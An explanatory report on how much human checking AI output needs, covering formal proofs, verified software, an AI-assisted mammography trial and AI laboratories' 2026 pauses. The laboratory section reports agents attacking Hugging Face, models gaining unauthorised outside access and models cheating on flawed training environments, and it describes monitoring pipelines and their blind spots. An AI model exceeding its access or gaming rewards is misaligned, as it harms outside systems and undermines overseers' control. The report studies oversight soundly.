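OpenAI announced its next results, a smaller batch of three, on 26 October. One would disprove the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations must be. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists are coordinating the review of that proof, including two who helped develop the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI is withholding another proof, of 1,147 pages, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This works like an intake limit, since other physicists don't have to spend time on the proof until the committee has finished.

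### How many human hours it saves

Formal proof used to take more human work than refereeing. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but had not been able to check all the computer calculations. Hales then started a project to formalise the proof, which he estimated would take 20 person-years. The team finished in 2014, after 11 years.

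AI now does most of the work of formalising proofs. By OpenAI's account in Mint, its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 more to formalise and verify the solution. For one of the three results announced on 26 October, OpenAI's system generated the final proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026).

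A rough estimate of the time this could save on the October release starts from about two manuscripts per problem. It uses illustrative rather than measured times: 40 hours for a specialist to referee each manuscript, or 80 per problem, and four hours to check a formal statement.

| Results | Number | Assumed hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a Lean proof (check the statement) | 156 | 4 | 624 |
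| Without a Lean proof (referee the papers) | 216 | 80 | 17,280 |
| All 372, if all had Lean proofs | 372 | 4 | 1,488 |

Under these assumptions, the results without Lean proofs account for almost 97% of the human work. Formalising them would cut the total from about 17,900 hours to about 1,500. OpenAI has said it will add more Lean proofs as it gets them, and each one would save other people far more time than they would spend on it.

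The largest saving in human reading time so far comes from a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November after working with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. One person would need about 50 years to read it at 200 lines an hour, the old recommended limit for reviewing code. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers on 21 November. But as of 25 November, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the statement at the top of the file was really the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

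These savings apply to finding out whether a theorem is true. Understanding why it is true still takes a person's time, and mathematicians need that understanding to develop new ideas from the proof. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

### Verified software

Programmers can prove things about software in much the same way. They write a specification of what the program must do, then prove that the code meets it for every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests try only some of the inputs.

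The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a proof of about 200,000 lines for a program of 8,700 lines. The proof took them about 11 person-years, not counting time spent on the tools they had to develop first.

AI can now write small programs along with proofs that they meet a formal specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested language models on this task with a benchmark of 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, 44% of those in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and 27% of those in Lean. Most of the tasks were far smaller than an operating system, and newer models would probably do better.

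Even a 27% success rate can be useful, because the checker rejects the failures before anyone spends time on them. A code reviewer given the same programs without proofs would have to read them to find the bad ones.

The benchmark's tasks came with specifications, but in ordinary work somebody has to write them. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of customers by name, and the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same customers as the input, including any who appear twice. If customers with the same name must stay in their original order, the specification has to include that too.

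An AI system could write the specification, but a person would have to check it. The company could test the specification by planting faults, as with human and AI reviewers. It could write several deliberately wrong programs, such as one that drops duplicate customers, and see whether the specification rules them out. If a wrong program passes, the specification is missing a requirement.

Specifications for software can also be long. The main specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines, which would take roughly 25 hours to read at 200 lines an hour, compared with 44 hours for the code. The nine-line statement of the weaker Riemann result saves a much larger share of the reading, because it replaces 199 pages. Verification is therefore most useful for software whose purpose is much simpler than its code, such as a file compressor, which must restore files exactly.

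The proof also depends on assumptions about what is outside the program. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler translated the code faithfully. Engineers can test such assumptions, but for a program that controls a medical device, they would also need an accurate description of how patients respond to it.

Outside mathematics and software, people can often specify only part of what they want. A computer can prove that a hospital's rota never gives a nurse two shifts at once and always puts enough staff on the ward. It could prove that the rota is fair only after the nurses had agreed on what fairness means.

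## Breast cancer screening with fewer human readings

No computer can prove that a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, shows no cancer. European guidelines therefore recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram in a screening programme. In difficult cases, two radiologists discuss the images before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that a second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. At their assumed speed of 50 readings an hour, finding each extra cancer takes about 45 hours of expert reading time. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so they have to decide which scans most need a second reader.

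### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested using AI risk scores to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a scan. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Two radiologists also read any scan the program failed to score.

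Every scan still had at least one human reader, and only radiologists could decide to recall a woman. The share of scans with a routine second reading fell from 100% to about 8%.

The table shows where the cancers were among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The last column is calculated at 50 readings an hour and leaves out the discussion meetings.

| AI score | Readers per scan | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women | Reading time per cancer found |
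|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | about 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | about half an hour |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. MASAI did not test whether hospitals could stop reading the lowest-scoring scans altogether, and the table leaves out any cancers that were missed.

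The scores are much less useful for identifying the cancers that people miss. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. In earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, compared with 45% of interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version raised the share for cancers found at screening from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. An organisation could greatly overestimate a triage tool if it tests the tool only on faults its reviewers have already caught.

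### Cancers found and cancers missed

The results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. A false positive is a woman radiologists recalled who did not have cancer.

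| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | |

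The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings, which would save about 970 hours at 50 readings an hour. The researchers did not measure the time radiologists actually spent.

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include the most harmful misses, and they generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

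However, the trial only had to show that the AI-supported method was not much worse. Before the trial began, the researchers decided how much possible harm they would tolerate in return for the saved work. They set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept the method if the data ruled out a larger increase in interval cancers. The upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside the margin. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean one more interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened.

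Interval cancers are only a rough measure of how well radiologists read, because only about 20% to 30% of them show highly suspicious signs when researchers look back at the earlier mammograms. If a quarter of the control group's 93 interval cancers showed such signs, readers missed about 23 visible cancers. An 18% rise in interval cancers would add about 17, and if all of those were visible, visible misses would rise by roughly 70%. The interval cancer result alone can't exclude such a rise, but the larger number of cancers found at screening makes it unlikely.

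Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Each group had three cancers that were of the lowest grade and still confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless.

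The researchers also had a plan in case the rule failed. They could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to three cancers per 1,000 women. When they checked, after 80,000 women had joined, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

MASAI provides much better evidence about reduced checking than the software company's records do, because the researchers deliberately reduced checking according to a written rule and compared the harm with that in a randomly assigned control group.

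But in the trial, AI also helped radiologists read the mammograms by showing them the score and, for scores of 8 or more, marking suspicious spots. Fewer readings without that help might have led to more misses. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The ratio of cancers detected by AI and one radiologist to those detected by two radiologists was 1.04 (1.00–1.09), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. That supports using fewer human readings, but again only with AI added.

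MASAI's radiologists were also mostly experienced and worked at one centre with one AI system. Only those with more than two years of experience could read scans alone.

### Why people miss rare faults

Radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

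The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But laboratory experiments show the same pattern. In one, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar difference with 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. They compared the original decisions with those of radiologists who read the same mammograms as a set, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later.

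| Setting | Cancers found, of 379 | Healthy women recalled, of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Set with half cancers, no AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Set with half cancers, with AI | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |

The original readers found fewer cancers than the later readers, despite having more information about each woman. However, the later readers also recalled far more healthy women, so part of the effect comes from a change in how suspicious a scan must look before a radiologist recalls a woman. Some reluctance to recall women is sensible when cancer is rare. Recalling a third of healthy women would mean more than 300 recalls for every 1,000 women screened, compared with about 20 in MASAI.

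If people who check AI output behave the same way, their detection rate will fall as the AI improves and faults become rarer. An organisation that tests its reviewers in a special session full of planted faults will also overestimate their usual detection rate. Planting a few known cases in the ordinary workload, as Evans and colleagues did, gives a more realistic estimate.

### When the AI is wrong

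Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
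|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was wrong, even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA, which published the study. The experiment doesn't show how many cancers these readers would miss in practice, because a wrong rating can still lead to the right decision about recall. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep using software that was wrong on 30% of scans.

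Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that a real AI system had both good and bad effects on radiologists' decisions. With AI, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women and found 16 cancers they had previously missed, but they missed 39 they had previously found. Their average decision time for two readings fell from 21 seconds to 13.

Experience gave more protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, and the AI sometimes marked healthy vessels by mistake. The three least experienced readers were certain that these vessels were healthy in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 readings both times. But the AI also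 helped the inexperienced readers with their main task, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

### Attempts to keep reviewers alert

Researchers have had limited success in getting people to notice rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts in one laboratory, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

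MASAI used the effect of rarity instead of trying to remove it. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew a scan was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. The overall results are compatible with this, but the trial did not test it separately.

To limit automation bias, MASAI's radiologists read each scan before turning on the AI's marks. They were willing to overrule the AI. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias in the false positives, though they warned that people might come to rely too much on the AI over time. False positives also can't show whether radiologists dismissed cancers because the AI gave a low score. The later count of interval cancers is somewhat reassuring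 on that point.

Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each AI output is, teaching them how the system arrives at its output, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, according to Medical Xpress (2023). His experiment did not test these ideas.

### Could the same rule work for other AI output?

Screening is an unusually stable task. Swedish radiologists knew they found about five cancers per 1,000 women, so the researchers could calculate how many women they needed and decide when to stop. The final results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined, and by then a newer version of the AI existed. An AI company that replaces its models every few months can't wait that long. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms to test new versions against known outcomes. A company could keep a similar collection of old outputs, but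 it could use them to test only the software, not how reviewers respond to it.

Screening programmes also learn about many of their misses, because a missed cancer often causes symptoms and doctors record the diagnosis in a cancer registry. A false figure in a report or a security hole in a program may never be found. In about 13 working days, the illustrative team with 8,000 outputs a day would have as many outputs as there were women in MASAI, but it would not know how many faults its reviewers had missed unless experts rechecked a random sample from each group.

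People who submit AI-written work can adapt to the rule for checking it, and so can AI systems during training, whereas a hospital's reading rule doesn't affect how tumours look. A checking rule that worked during a trial could therefore stop working once people relied on it.

The number of women invited for screening also changes slowly. Cutting readings by 44% lets the same radiologists handle about 1.8 times as many scans. At the software company, pull requests roughly tripled in just over a year, so growth would have used up the same saving in well under a year.

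Finally, a missed cancer harms one patient, while a single fault in widely used software can harm millions. A 20% margin on the number of misses is a poor safety standard for such software, because one extra miss could do more damage than all the others combined.

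## AI laboratories that slowed their own systems in 2026

AI laboratories can't plan reviews as far ahead as screening programmes can, because their own AI systems do a large and fast-growing share of their work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of that work for days or weeks while they improved how they supervised it.

### How much there is to supervise

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but reviewers still have to check the extra code, and the company reports that human code review has become "a new bottleneck." An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have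 caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

By August, Claude was also "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines leading as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

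The best available figure on how much of this people read comes from Anthropic's monitoring. One program screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. A second program analyses the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week. These go to further automated review, and only about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

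People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. At ten minutes each, the illustrative team of ten could read 1,800 a week, so reading all 100,000 in a week would take about 560 reviewers. Ten minutes is probably too short for a long piece of agent work. The software chooses the 50 cases, so Anthropic learns little from them about behaviour that the software ranks too low. These figures exclude the work that engineers read from the agents they direct.

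By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, its agents had run for less time in total than its people worked. People still steer much of what the agents do. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But a researcher who redirects an agent halfway through a task may not read the result closely. As agents improve and need less steering, people will also have fewer occasions to notice problems by chance.

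Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company identified its own agents as the likely cause on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, the illustrative team would need nearly ten working days to read them all. People can investigate an incident of that size afterwards, but they would need software to spot it while it was happening.

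### What the companies stopped

The table lists the four main slowdowns. The dates and reasons come from the companies' own statements, some of them through the press.

| Slowdown | What stopped | Main stated reason | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments, for about a month | New environments arrived faster than the company could vet them | Environments that passed a new review |
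| Anthropic, after the July incidents | External cybersecurity tests, and higher-risk training for several weeks | Time to add live monitoring and stronger isolation | The tests and most training, by 31 August |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Training under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Stronger security after a model gained limited internet access | Both, on 1 October |

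Anthropic's April freeze is the clearest case of a laboratory slowing down because it could not keep up with checking. It concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Each task and its scoring rule make up an environment, and if the rule has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and by spring the flaws were accumulating faster than the company could filter or fix them.

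During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Each one had to pass the new review before another training run could use it. This worked like an intake limit, except that Anthropic also controlled the supply of environments, so it could hold new ones back without turning anyone away.

Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer, so more reviewer hours would not have solved the whole problem. To learn what such mistakes could lead to, the company trained a model on 80 real environments with known flaws. In simulations, this model was far more willing than the company's released models to do harm to get a high score. Every environment in the experiment was flawed, so the result doesn't show how much damage a few flawed environments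 would do among many good ones. Still, a missed flaw in training can affect everything the model later produces, so reviewers should check a much larger share of environments than of ordinary outputs.

In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. The company says its use of agents had outgrown its usual methods of access control and monitoring. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. In effect, Anthropic gave up some output to gain expert hours. Staff spent many of those hours restricting what agents could reach, which reduces the damage from unchecked work.

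Anthropic's second slowdown followed its disclosure on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Human checking was a smaller part of the problem this time, but it delayed the restart. At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review.

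OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused in August because it needed to strengthen its research systems and extend automated monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI did not cite a shortage of human reviewers. The expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. Like other AI review, it can grow with the number of agents.

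People still make the final decision in OpenAI's system. When the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule protects safety when reviewers are overloaded, whereas reviewers under pressure in an ordinary queue tend to let work through unread. If ten alarms arrive together and a team needs 20 minutes for each, it can clear only one in time, and the other nine activities are paused. The rule doesn't cover breaches the software fails to flag, and frequent false alarms would give OpenAI a reason to relax it.

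OpenAI's September pause also had more to do with containment than with reviewers. The company had teams of AI agents test its defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

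Stopping one kind of work doesn't necessarily leave less to supervise. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then an unreleased model, after early evidence that it might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Over the next week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But researchers used 17.2% more for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Moving work to less capable models probably made it safer, but it can't have freed many hours for anyone who also had to check those models' work.

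### The cost of checking everything

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It argues that a laboratory that stops alone mostly changes who is in front, and that everyone may be less safe if the least cautious developer takes the lead.

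A hypothetical example shows what a careful developer gives up. Two companies each produce 1,000 outputs a week and have just enough reviewers to check them all. Both increase their reviewer hours by 20% a year. The careful company releases only what its reviewers have checked, so its output also grows by 20% a year. The fast company doubles its output every year and checks a smaller share of it each year. As with the illustrative team, 2% of outputs are faulty and reviewers notice 70% of the faults in the outputs they check.

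| Year | Careful company's weekly output | Fast company's weekly output | Fast company's coverage | Faults that escape, careful | Faults that escape, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 60% | 7 | 23 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 4,000 | 36% | 9 | 60 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 8,000 | 21.6% | 10 | 136 |

After three years, the fast company produces 4.6 times as much as the careful one and lets through 13 times as many faults. All of its extra output is unchecked, and one in 50 of those outputs is faulty, so it makes more money than the careful company unless an escaped fault costs it more than 50 outputs earn. If other people bear nine-tenths of the harm, a fault has to do damage worth 500 outputs before the fast company loses money by skipping checks.

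The careful company could match its rival without lowering coverage only if it cut the time per check by 40% every year and kept its detection rate at 70%. AI laboratories may face more pressure than the companies in this example, because their output includes tools that speed up their next round of work. However, the fast company could lose its customers or its permission to operate after a serious accident.

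A short pause sets a company back far less than growing only as fast as people can check. A company that doubles its output every year and stops for two weeks ends up about 3% behind where it would have been. That may be why both laboratories accepted pauses of a few weeks, but neither has committed to limiting its growth this way. Once a pause ends, the amount of output to check grows as fast as before, so the lasting benefit comes from what the staff build in the meantime, such as Anthropic's new review process.

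Available evidence suggests that development has sped up despite the pauses. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes a METR analysis which estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

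That finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that code review had become a bottleneck. Review may slow the company without stopping it, or automated reviewers may have taken over enough of the work to ease the bottleneck. In the second case, the company would be moving faster partly because people check a smaller share of the code. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

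Governments and rivals give the laboratories little help in slowing down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic was preparing to go public, and investors may not welcome slower growth.

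### Proposals for a slower pace

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how well people oversee agents. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has also said that laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

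A few evaluators could not read all the work of 30,000 agents, but they could test the company's monitoring as they would any AI reviewer, by planting known faults and rechecking a random sample of the transcripts it had passed. Four people could recheck 300 transcripts in about two weeks if each transcript took an hour.

The most serious objection to embedded evaluators is that the company can still control what everyone else learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows this problem, although it came from a separate arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions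 because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR's judgment instead of examining the evidence. One remedy would be to give several evaluators the same unredacted material and have them assess it separately.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for government regulation and for the industry to support a broader slowdown. If every leading developer slowed down together, none would have to accept the careful company's losses in the example. Reviewers and safety researchers would gain time, and a company that kept coverage high would have less to fear from one that didn't.

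It is hard to verify that every laboratory has slowed down. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead. A credible agreement would have to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries, and settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that restricting only the most capable models could leave total computing use almost unchanged, because researchers could switch to work the agreement didn't cover. Inspectors would therefore need to see what the computers were doing as well as how many were running.

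A third approach is to require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, before a large training run begins. OpenAI moved in this direction in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller ones had produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards. In September, it said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This fits the view of Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that pacing means giving laboratories enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than imposing a fixed delay. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports her view and a warning that market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last.

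A safety case could use experts' time well, because a few people can study one important decision closely instead of skimming thousands of outputs. But evidence from a small training run may not hold for a larger one, because the larger model may learn to do things the smaller one could not. Anthropic had a related problem with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it did not detect until late in training that the model tended to cheat on its training tasks. A safety case would therefore need checkpoints during the run, with people who have time to examine the new evidence and the authority to stop the run. If AI agents produce most of that evidence, someone has to check their work too.
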